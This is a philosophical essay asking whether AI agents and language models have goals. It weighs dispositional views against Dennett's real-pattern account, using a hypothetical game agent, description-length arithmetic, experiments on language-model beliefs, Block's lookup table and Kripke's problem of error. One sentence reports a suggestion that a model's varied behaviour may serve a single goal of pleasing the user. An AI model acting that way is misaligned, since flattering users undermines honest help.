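A better case for the goal would use the agent's moves. Suppose each level takes 200 moves and the agent has four buttons. A plain list of the moves takes 2 bits per move, or 400,000 bits in all. Now suppose someone who can see each level's layout and assumes the agent is trying to get the coin can predict 90 per cent of its moves. Correcting her mistakes would take about 125,000 bits. The success rate doesn't help to shorten the list, because we can't use it to predict which button the agent will press next.

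### A stricter test

A reflex, such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way", is another possible description of the agent's behaviour. If the reflex predicts the agent's moves just as well as the goal does, it is hard to see what the goal adds. In 2007, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter version of the test, meant to deal with such cases. It requires that a real pattern be projectible and that no better description make it redundant.

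A pattern is projectible if someone can use it to work out cases they haven't observed. A code that compressed the agent's 200,000 moves but couldn't be used to predict its moves in the next level would fail this condition, whereas a goal lets us predict the agent's behaviour in any new level of the usual kind. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman even says that there are no real things without projectibility.

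The condition about better descriptions is harder to state. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez read Ladyman and Ross as ruling out a pattern only if a simpler one can reconstruct all the data. They show that this condition counts too many patterns as real. Suppose someone claims that the coin agent is trying to get the coin and that its lucky number is 8,317,442. The claim still contains information about the agent's moves, and perhaps nothing simpler would reproduce every one of them, so it would count as describing a real pattern despite the useless number.

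Suñé and Martínez suggest a replacement. Let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern P, and let K(D | P) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

A pattern Q is dispensable for a set of data if a simpler pattern provides all the information about the data that Q does. A pattern is real if it is informative and not dispensable for at least one genuine set of data.

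This gives sensible results for the coin agent. The goal is dispensable for the record of successes, because the success rate is simpler and just as informative. The agent's weights do not make the goal dispensable for its moves, because although someone could work out every move from the weights alone, they take far more space to write down than the goal. A reflex such as "run right and jump" could make the goal dispensable, since it is short, and it might explain many of the 870 levels that the agent completed without having to find another way past an obstacle. The 80 levels in which it did find another way are therefore better evidence of a goal.

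McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that any such test can separate real patterns from spurious ones. We can split any set of data into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways, and scientists often accept several of the resulting patterns at once. Sea level, for instance, is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of variations in gravity, and 0.2 metres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other for more local reasons. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

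A supporter of the pattern account can reply that most of these ways of splitting the data don't compress it. If we subtract an arbitrary pattern, the remainder usually takes as many bits to write down as the original data. The sea-level example shows that several patterns in the same data can be real, but this is not a problem for the account. "Mostly moves right", "jumps at pits" and "is trying to reach the end" could all be real patterns in what the coin agent does.

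Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is a misleading model, because there is only one kind of data on a glider. In science, real objects usually show up in several independent kinds of data. For example, the last doubters accepted atoms when quite different methods of counting them agreed. A person's desire to win at chess shows in her moves, in what she says and in how she spends her evenings. The coin agent's goal shows only in which buttons it presses, unless researchers also find traces of it in the network. By this standard, the evidence that it has a goal is fairly weak.

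### Does the answer depend on the language?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. We could describe the coin agent's entire record with one letter if our language had "Z" as shorthand for it. In a language with no word for coins, it might take a paragraph to say what the agent is after. It seems odd that whether the agent has a goal should depend on someone's vocabulary.

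Dennett answers the version of this objection that uses a short name, such as "F", as the description of a frame. A general system would need a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, so some of the names would be as long as the bit map.

Suñé and Martínez also give a mathematical reply. The shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The goal saves about 0.71 bits per level, so with enough levels the saving will exceed any constant. But 1,000 levels save only 684 bits, and a translation program could easily be longer. A test on 100,000 levels would be much safer, because it would save about 71,000 bits.

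Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the same mathematics creates a different problem for the account. A purely mechanical description of a system can include a general program for working out what an agent with a given goal would do. The mechanical description of an agent is then longer than the description of it as an agent by at most the length of that program. If only length matters, the advantage of treating something as an agent is therefore also limited to a constant, however much data we collect. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time it takes to compute a prediction.

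This response seems right, and it fits the chess player, where attributing the goal mainly saved calculation. But it makes the account depend more on the observer than the bar-code frames suggest. Someone with a very fast computer may not mind a long calculation, and no fact about the system determines how many seconds of computing are worth one bit.

### Agents and devices

Without some penalty for complicated descriptions, anything could count as an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that one can always describe a system as believing that it will fail to reach its goal unless it acts exactly as it does. Such a description would fit any behaviour, so it doesn't explain why the system behaves as it does.

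Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as a "device", which responds mechanically to its inputs, with describing it as an "agent", which chooses actions that serve a goal. They think a falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

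Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's moves themselves. The device descriptions were tables that gave a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The agent descriptions assumed that the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes made mistakes. For each path, they calculated how probable the moves were on average under each kind of description. The less probable the moves, the more bits it takes to record them. The table gives their results, converted to bits.

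| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Followed the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Changed balloons on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

If we initially consider the two kinds of description equally likely, the 10-bit difference for the path to the magenta balloon makes "agent" more than 900 times as likely as "device". The random path is like frame F, because neither description is shorter than a plain list of the moves, which takes 200 bits for 100 moves in four directions.

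The results also depend on which goals the experimenters allowed. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that the triangle kept the same goal throughout, describing the path on which it changed balloons as an agent's took 133 bits, and "device" became the better description. They also considered only the four balloons as goals, so they never tested "it wants to avoid walls" as an explanation of the wall-following path. They expect that a simple reflex would still explain that path better, which is plausible, but the figures in the table don't show this.

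Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to make such measurements practical for larger systems. They take the probability of getting a given policy by choosing a reward at random and then a policy that is nearly the best for it, and divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by choosing a policy at random. The higher the ratio, the more goal-directed the policy. They generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell optimal policies from random ones. Optimal policies got stuck less often repeating an action that left them in the same state, and this was the feature that best distinguished them from random policies.

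Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, some to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a text and others to predict only one or ten. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these versions apart, even on a new set of maths problems. Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary. A model trained to predict fewer tokens is also a poor proxy for a model with a goal, so we can learn little about language models' goals from the experiment.

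### A test with language models

In a much larger test, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked whether an observer could predict what a model would do by assuming that it had a certain degree of belief. They used nine models and three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

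For every case, they asked each model 16 separate questions. Three asked in different ways how likely the answer was to be yes. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these gave a probability above which the model should act, some specified how bad each kind of mistake would be, and some offered a bet. Many were equivalent. For example, someone who should act if the probability is at least one third should also accept a bet that wins two points if the answer is yes and loses one if it is no.

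Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated it from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They also required that a yes decision become more likely as the degree of belief rose. Without such a restriction, one number could encode any behaviour, just as "Z" could stand for the coin agent's whole record.

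For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. One hidden number was enough, since allowing a second made no detectable difference.

The pattern was also projectible. When Smolin and Wilder fitted their model to two of the three kinds of problem, or two of the three ways of presenting a decision, it still predicted the strongest models' decisions well in the third. Because they also predicted a model's actions from its statements and its statements from its actions, their evidence comes closer than a record of button presses to the independent kinds of data that Ladyman asks for.

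The pattern depends on a model's reasoning as well as its weights. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times, giving a probability each time. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on the reasoning it had just produced. Two copies of the same model can therefore differ in what they believe about a patient, and presumably in their goals too.

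This is good evidence that treating capable language models as believers helps to predict them, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because in 12 of the 13 decisions the prompt specified what to aim for through a threshold, a set of costs or a bet. The strongest models mostly acted on these instructions, while weaker ones often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. A similar test for goals would leave the instructions out. Researchers would infer a model's goal from some of its choices, then check whether that goal predicted the rest better than a simple list of habits did.

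## How far the two accounts coincide

The dispositional account and the pattern account start from different ideas but may reach almost the same conclusions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare narrow dispositionalism, which leaves out conscious experience, with interpretationism, the family of views that includes the pattern account. They conclude that the two differ mainly in emphasis. On both views, a system's beliefs and desires depend on how it is disposed to act, including what it is disposed to say, in a variety of possible circumstances.

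The views are so close that philosophers sometimes state them with the same quotation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Stalnaker's definition of desire to explain dispositionalism. In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use it to explain interpretationism, and mention dispositionalism in a footnote as a closely related view. Schwitzgebel says that his own account is perhaps what follows from a broadly Rylean and Dennettian approach if we treat inner experience as just as important as behaviour. (Gilbert Ryle's 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* explained mental states largely in terms of dispositions.)

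Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a claim about which systems have goals and leave open what having a goal consists in. They cite William Child's distinction between two versions of interpretationism. On the "constitutive" version, having a goal consists in being interpretable as having it. On the "non-constitutive" version, a system has a goal if and only if it is interpretable as having it, and they rely only on this weaker thesis. Two accounts could agree about every system and still disagree about what having a goal consists in. Similarly, a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, but having equal sides is not the same as having equal angles.

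### Where the pattern is

Whether the claim is true depends on which behaviour we look for the pattern in. On one reading, the pattern is in what the system actually does during its existence. For the coin agent, this is a list of pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where each s is a screen and a is the button the agent pressed. On the other reading, the pattern is in what the system would do over some range of inputs S, whether or not it ever receives them. This is the policy π(a | s) for every s in S.

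Suppose a second agent presses buttons at random and, by chance, produces exactly the same list as the coin agent. If the pattern is in the list, the random agent has every goal that the coin agent has. If the pattern is in what the agents would do, the random agent has none of these goals, because it would probably get stuck near the start if it played the same levels again. A dispositionalist would agree that it has none of them. So if only actual behaviour counts, the two accounts disagree about the random agent, and also about goals that a system never has occasion to act on.

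Dennett's text supports both readings. He says a pattern exists "in some data", and he places the pattern of belief in observable behaviour. But he also asks us to think of each frame of dots as a window on a much larger world of further data, and he imagines people using patterns to bet on the next item in a series. These passages are inconclusive, because the further data could just be more of what actually happens. The wider reading gets its clearest support from a later passage, where he treats statements about beliefs as indirect measurements of something spread through "the behavioral dispositions of the brain (and body)".

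The wider reading also fits better with what Dennett says about causes. His point about the "Free Lunch" sign depends on what would happen if its meaning changed, not only on what happened. Schwitzgebel seems to read him this way, since he groups Dennett with philosophers who define attitudes by actual and hypothetical patterns of behaviour. A supporter of the pattern account should probably accept the wider reading, if only to avoid attributing goals to the lucky random agent.

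On this reading, patterns depend wholly on dispositions. If two agents have the same policy for every input in S, any description that fits one will fit the other equally well. But agents with different policies can also share a pattern. One agent might jump early at every pit and another late, while both try to reach the end.

### From dispositions to goals

Both sides can agree that the dispositions fix the goal and still disagree about how. Schwitzgebel matches the dispositions to a stereotype, while a supporter of the pattern account assumes that the system is rational and looks for a compact description.

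These methods can give different results when people are irrational in typical ways. Schwitzgebel describes a man who believes he is God's gift to women. When women reject him, he tends to explain it away or quickly forget it, which is part of what we expect from someone with this belief. A rational man would become less confident. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* gives one way to make this precise. If we can treat a system as having certain probabilities, then after it receives new information we should be able to treat it as having the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. On the pattern account, the man's excuses are noise or evidence of some other belief or desire, but for Schwitzgebel they help to show that he believes he is God's gift to women. The same can happen with goals, since people expect someone who wants to be famous to envy celebrities, although envy does little to make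 him famous.

Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism is closer to the pattern account here because his formula already assumes rationality. Doing what would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true is roughly what it is to act rationally. But the formula includes no test of compactness. If we define acting broadly, a falling stone is disposed to do what gets it to the ground, and someone who relies on the formula alone needs another reason to deny that the stone wants to get there. The pattern account already has one, since attributing the goal to the stone doesn't shorten the description of its fall.

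The methods also treat rare conditions differently. Suppose S consists of 1,000 levels, and the coin is halfway along in 10 of them. The agent always heads for the end. It gets the coin in 95 per cent of the ordinary levels and runs past it in all 10 of the others. The hypothesis that it is trying to get the coin is therefore wrong in about 60 levels. Recording those exceptions takes about 327 bits, and stating the goal takes another 30. The total of about 357 bits is much less than the 1,000 bits needed to list whether the agent got the coin in each level.

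The hypothesis that the agent is trying to reach the end does better, at about 316 bits, because it correctly predicts that the agent will miss the 10 moved coins. But Dennett counts a pattern as real if using it to describe the data takes fewer bits than the bit map, so "get the coin" also qualifies. A dispositionalist would say that the agent matches "wants the coin" poorly, since following a moved coin is central to that stereotype however rarely the coin moves. If the coin were halfway along in 500 of the levels, "get the coin" would be wrong about 525 times and would save nothing, so both accounts would reject it.

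Schwitzgebel also separates goals from beliefs less sharply. He describes a young neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan lived his whole life as though the truck mattered more, we could say that he wanted it more, valued it more, or believed it was more important. For Schwitzgebel, these all describe nearly the same dispositions. Someone who uses the intentional stance needs a clearer division, because she predicts what Ethan will do by combining what he wants with what he thinks will get it.

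| | Stalnaker | Schwitzgebel | Pattern account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a goal fit | The system tends to do what would achieve it if its beliefs were true | Its dispositions match enough of the stereotype | Assuming that it rationally pursues the goal shortens the description of its behaviour |
| Typical but irrational reactions | Don't help to show the goal | Help to show the goal | Noise |
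| Rare conditions | No rule | Matter if they are central to the stereotype | Matter more the more often they occur in the range |
| Feelings | Not required | Part of the stereotype | Matter only if they affect behaviour |

### Feelings

The last row shows the clearest difference between Schwitzgebel and Dennett. Suppose a father hid his disappointment at his daughter's grades so well that it never affected anything he did. For Schwitzgebel, the disappointment would still be some evidence that the father wanted her to succeed. Schwitzgebel argues that we care about people's inner lives as well as their conduct, and that words like "want" should pick out what we care about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that, to their knowledge, he has never argued that a profile including experience explains more than one limited to dispositions to act and think.

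Some philosophers give feelings an even larger role by holding the hedonic theory of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If machines can't feel pleasure, this theory implies that they have no desires, whereas on Schwitzgebel's account they could still be in-between cases. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt the hedonic theory because it seems possible to want to do one's duty without getting any pleasure from it.

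Schwitzgebel's account may allow a more generous verdict on machines. People say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, although the stereotype for this belief includes a tendency to say that there is one. He suggests that we disregard that part of the stereotype, which misleads nobody because everyone knows that dogs can't talk. If we likewise disregarded feelings for machines, his account would give much the same results as a narrow one.

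This seems fine for the coin agent, since few people would suppose it feels disappointed when it falls into a pit. It is riskier for a language model that writes fluently about having hopes. Listeners will disagree about whether the model has feelings, so "the model wants to help" will suggest different things to different people.

### Block's lookup table

Both accounts face an objection that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. Each time a judge typed a remark, their machine would find a stored conversation that began the same way as the current one and print its next line. The machine could keep up its side of any hour-long conversation, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what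 it would answer.

We can make the same objection about goals. The coin agent's policy is a function, so in principle someone could write it out as a table that gives the probability of each button for every possible screen. A machine that used this table would have exactly the same dispositions to act as the coin agent. It would match the same behavioural stereotypes, and attributing the same goals to it would shorten a description of its behaviour. If the coin agent is trying to reach the end, then so is this machine, at least on the pattern account and on any dispositional account that considers only action. It may seem hard to believe that a machine that only looks up entries is trying to do anything.

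One reply is that nobody could build the table. Even if the screen had only 64 rows of 64 dots, each black or white, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible screens, or about 10¹²³³, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that his argument was about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable.

A smaller table is possible, but it would probably fail tests on new inputs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a network learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we do on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new sums. By its 10,000th pass through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on new sums too. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on games of Othello that began with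 three of the four possible opening moves, and it did just as well in games that began with the fourth. So for real machines, the difference between memorising and using a general method often shows up in their dispositions.

This doesn't answer Block's argument about the full table, but a dispositionalist could require more than the right actions. The machine goes straight from a screen to a button, so it doesn't seem to make plans or reject conflicting aims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini include dispositions to do these things in narrow dispositionalism. However, they also point out that, at least for Stalnaker, a state counts as a belief or desire because of its role in explaining behaviour. If the same is true of plans, the machine may count as having them, since it behaves just like something that plans. To rule the machine out, the dispositionalist would have to look for planning in its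 internal processing, which would be a large concession to representationalists.

A supporter of the pattern account can also say that having a goal takes more than being interpretable as having it. Child calls this "supplemented" interpretationism, as opposed to the "pure" kind, on which interpretability is enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Dennett the further condition that treating something as a believer must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. Whether the machine meets this condition depends on whether "better" means shorter or easier to use. The goal is far shorter to state than the table, but anyone who has the table can find the next move in a single step, which is easier than working out what a rational agent would do.

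The remaining option is to accept that the machine has a goal. Schwitzgebel is willing to say that aliens made of balsa wood could value molybdenum, and a lookup table seems no worse a basis for values than balsa wood. But his aliens have feelings and make plans, so he needn't say the same about a machine that has only the right outputs. For a system as simple as the coin agent, accepting that it has a goal seems reasonable, since most people don't mind saying that a thermostat aims at 70 degrees. It is much harder to accept that a lookup table could want someone's friendship.

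### Recent views on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss whether language models meet the interpretationist's conditions and leave the question open. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork left by different stages of training and different instructions. The first seems the weakest, because an employee told to deliver a parcel can have the goal of delivering it.

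They think instability may be the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to find one goal behind everything it does. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. A dispositionalist of Schwitzgebel's kind doesn't need either explanation. She can say that the model's dispositions are split, like those of the half-grateful manager Alfred, and describe which prompts lead it to pursue which aims.

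Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman favour the idea of separate agents. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein explains their view, "objective interpretationism", by comparing psychology with geology. Whether there are tectonic plates depends on whether the best geological theory includes them. Likewise, he argues, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on whether the best theory of its behaviour includes them, and that theory can include them even if the system has no structured internal representations. He rejects calling these states merely "as if" states, since nobody says that about tectonic plates.

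Goldstein and Lederman's requirement that beliefs and desires be part of the best theory is close to the pattern account, but it gives the observer a smaller role. Dennett lets the observer choose between conflicting interpretations that work equally well. Under Goldstein and Lederman's requirement, one interpretation should usually be best, although they would still need to say what happens in a tie.

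Chalmers is more cautious in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that the systems we talk to are "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Roughly, a system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that desires it. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that an interpretationist would define real desires this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for a new term. Congdon can therefore say that Anthropic's model Claude quasi-desires to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists, without claiming that it really wants to.

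Chalmers's "quasi-interpretivism" is therefore not a third account of goals. A supporter of the pattern account would say that quasi-desires are desires, while Schwitzgebel could say that a system with quasi-desires matches part of the stereotype. Like Goldstein and Lederman, Chalmers ties each quasi-agent to a conversation and its memory rather than to the model as a whole. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories at work and at home.

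Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, defend a method compatible with either account. They think researchers should start by studying what language models do in many different settings, and can set aside whether the models have mental states while doing so. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that her client is innocent. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that the usual tests of a network's internal activity can distinguish the two, because both would guide what the model says.

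They suggest varying four things: the model's weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. A dispositionalist could use this list to fill in a profile, and a supporter of the pattern account could use it to choose the range of inputs.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires to be easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a model desires. They don't oppose looking inside, but think behaviour should guide the search. They borrow an example from neuroscientists who make the same point about brains: someone who had studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight.

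## How each account makes room for error

The coin agent died or got stuck in 50 of its 1,000 training levels. Most people would say it failed in those levels, but an agent can only fail at something it was trying to do. Both accounts therefore have to explain why the 50 levels count as failures at one goal rather than successes at another.

When the agent doesn't arrive, there are at least three possible errors. The agent may fail at its own goal, for example by jumping too late to clear a pit. It may act on a false belief, such as by leaping towards a ledge that is only part of the background picture. Or the observer may be wrong about the goal. If the agent spends the whole level on a high platform where no enemy can touch it, perhaps it was trying to stay alive and succeeded.

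A philosopher who believes in stored goals, such as Fodor, could easily identify performance errors by comparing what the agent did with the goal that its network represents. Dispositionalists and supporters of the pattern account have no stored goal to compare behaviour with, so they have to find a standard in the same behaviour that contains the errors.

### Masks, finks and mimics

A dispositionalist can say that the agent was still disposed to reach the end in those 50 levels, but something stopped the disposition from showing. This requires giving up the simple conditional analysis, on which an object is disposed to respond to a trigger in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way whenever the trigger occurred. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, go through the cases that have led many philosophers to reject the analysis.

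A mask leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect. Suppose a fire in a fireplace is disposed to burn the house down if it gets too hot, but a heat detector will drop steel plates around the fireplace before the fire can spread. The plates contain the fire, though it still burns just as fiercely behind them.

A fink removes the disposition before it can take effect. If the heat detector sets off a sprinkler instead, the sprinkler puts out the fire and so removes the fire's disposition to burn down the house.

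A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. An iron cooking pot isn't fragile, but it will break if someone strikes it while a grenade with a sensitive detonator is attached.

All of these could happen to the coin agent. A faulty program that ignored every tenth button press would mask the agent's disposition to reach the end. A program that scrambled the agent's weights whenever a pit came into view would be a fink. If a bug carried every character to the right, even an agent that pressed buttons at random might reach the end, so some arrivals may not be evidence of a goal.

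Masks can also be permanent. In the blog post *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017), Schwitzgebel imagines a planet called PureWater, where technologies stop anything from dissolving. Some are membranes that close around an object as soon as it enters the water. He thinks solubility would still be a disposition, since dispositions manifest only when nothing interferes.

### Kripke's objection

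In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised the best-known problem that error poses for dispositional accounts. He was writing about what people mean by their words, but the same problem arises for goals.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. We assume that by "plus" she means addition, but all her past answers also fit "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The dispositionalist says that what she meant depends on what she would have answered. If she would have said 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, she meant addition, and if she would have said 5, she meant quus.

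Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. In Handfield and Bird's example, someone adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466. If her dispositions determine what she means, and she was disposed to say 456, then she must mean a function slightly different from addition, for which 456 is correct. By this reasoning, nobody could make a mistake. Kripke adds that dispositions concern what a person will say, while a rule concerns what she ought to say.

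We can bend the coin agent's goal in the same way, to "reach the end, except in these 50 levels, where the aim is to stop exactly where the agent stopped". If the agent would do the same things again in the same levels, its dispositions fit this goal perfectly, while "reach the end" is wrong in those 50 levels. It seems absurd to say that the agent has the bent goal, but the dispositionalist needs to explain why it doesn't.

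Martin and Heil (1998), in *Rules and powers*, reply that Kripke's argument depends on the simple conditional analysis. As Handfield and Bird report their view, someone can give a wrong sum while still being disposed to give the correct one, if a mask or a fink interferes. For example, a loud noise may have distracted her as she was about to carry a digit. She was still following the rule for addition, and the noise explains her mistake.

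Handfield and Bird accept this explanation for the loud noise but not for many other mistakes. They describe Saul, who adds 187 and 23 in silence, with pencils, paper and enough coffee, and forgets to carry. Whatever interfered was part of Saul. They argue that an object can't have a disposition if a relatively permanent part of its own nature would always stop that disposition from showing.

Their best example is about milk. Joon is lactose intolerant, but he can drink milk if he mixes in lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. The lactase masks his intolerance, and he is still intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase. Nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant but has a built-in mask. (The philosopher Michael Fara disagrees with the general claim, and thinks that some objects do have both a disposition and an internal mask for it.)

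If Handfield and Bird are right, a dispositionalist can't attribute most of the coin agent's failures to masks. As far as anyone knows, the game worked properly in all 50 levels, and the same weights that took the agent to the end of the other 950 also produced its badly timed jumps. A dispositionalist might instead ascribe the goal to only part of the network. Handfield and Bird point out that a pile of uranium may be disposed to melt down even though the whole reactor, with its safety rods, is not. Similarly, one part of the network might choose the route while another times the jumps, sometimes badly. But nobody could know this without looking inside the network, and the dispositional account was meant to work without requiring any particular inner structure.

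### Normal conditions

Another reply is that the agent would reach the end under normal conditions. This is circular if "normal" means that the agent makes no mistakes, because we would have to know the agent's goal to identify the conditions that are supposed to explain it. Kripke makes the same objection to defining what someone means in terms of the answers she would give when nothing goes wrong.

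We can avoid the circle by describing normal conditions without mentioning success. For the coin agent, normal conditions could be levels of the usual kind in a game that runs at the usual speed and registers every button press. But the 50 failures happened under these conditions, so the dispositionalist also has to allow that a disposition can sometimes fail for no special reason.

Schwitzgebel allows for error because he treats a disposition as a generalisation about what would happen across a range of normal conditions, not a claim about any particular instance. Someone can be disposed to interpret her colleagues charitably even if bad moods stop her from doing so most of the time. The coin agent reaches the end of 95 per cent of normal levels, so on this view it has a strong disposition to do so, along with a narrower disposition to die at a particular pit in one level.

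This makes error possible, but it doesn't rule out the bent goal, which fits all 1,000 levels. Schwitzgebel's account helps here because it relies on stereotypes. People expect someone who wants to reach a place to take detours, speed up when time is short, and try again after a fall, but they have no stereotype of someone who wants to reach a place except on 50 arbitrary occasions. But whether the agent failed then depends partly on what people find characteristic, and Kripke's sceptic would ask why their judgement should settle it.

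What an agent does after a mistake is also evidence of what it was trying to do. The woman who wrote 456 will probably correct it if someone points out the digit she forgot to carry, while someone who meant the bent function would have nothing to correct. An agent that misses a jump, lands on a lower platform and climbs back up was presumably trying to get across. This evidence isn't conclusive, since some people are too stubborn to correct their mistakes and others will "correct" a right answer if told to. And if a fall kills the agent, there is no later behavior to observe.

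Jared Warren's 2020 reply to Kripke uses the fact that people do long sums in short steps. Someone who can add single digits and carry is disposed to do each step of a very long sum correctly, even if she would die before finishing it. Warren treats her disposition to add as made up of these simpler dispositions. He is mainly answering a different objection of Kripke's, that people's dispositions are finite while addition applies to infinitely many numbers, but the idea also helps explain how someone disposed to add can make many mistakes. If she gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, she has a very strong disposition to do each step correctly, but she will get a sum of 70 steps right only about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), and longer sums less often.

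Suppose each level has 20 jumps and the agent is equally likely to miss any of them. To finish 95 per cent of levels, it has to make about 99.7 per cent of its jumps. The same agent would finish a level with 300 jumps less than half the time, but it would be strange to conclude that it had stopped trying to reach the end.

Kripke's objection can arise again for single steps, because someone may get 8 plus 7 wrong every time. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* suggests the more radical response of no longer explaining meaning by standards of correctness. For a speaker on her own, the stability of her dispositions matters instead. A one-time slip is then a departure from what she usually does. But if she always says that 8 plus 7 is 16, it is hard to see how this could be a mistake by her own lights. Likewise, an agent that died at the same pit in every replay of a level would not count as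 failing there, which most engineers would find hard to accept.

### Errors as noise

On the pattern account, an error is noise, meaning behaviour that can't be predicted from the goal. This gives a fairly good answer to the problem of bent goals, which include the exceptions in the goal itself. Stating "reach the end" takes about 30 bits, and listing the 50 exceptions takes another 286. Stating the bent goal also takes about 316 bits, because it has to include the same list. Only "reach the end" is projectible, since the list doesn't help us predict what the machine will do on level 1,001. This is a good reason to call "reach the end" the goal and treat the exceptions as noise.

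The problem is harder when the failures follow a pattern of their own. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he loses less often but has to work harder on each bet. Brown may say his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich, perhaps richer, because he has time to make more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

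Suppose Brown studies the coin agent and notices that 45 of its 50 failures happened in the 60 levels that contain an unusually wide pit. If he tells us which levels those are, listing the failures takes about 94 bits instead of 286, which is a large saving even if stating the rule about wide pits takes another 30 bits. Brown's rule could be that the agent wants to reach the end but can't jump that far, or that it wants to reach the end unless there is a wide pit, in which case it wants to fall in. The two rules predict exactly the same arrivals and are about equally short.

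The agent's moves can help show whether it wanted to fall into the pit or misjudged the jump. An agent that wanted to fall could walk off the edge. If the coin agent takes a run-up, jumps at the last moment and lands slightly short, its moves are much easier to predict if we assume it wants to get across. We could learn more by adding a bridge on a longer route. An agent that knew it couldn't clear the pit should take the bridge, while one that overestimated its jump should leap and die. A dispositionalist can use the same evidence, since these are all facts about how the agent would respond.

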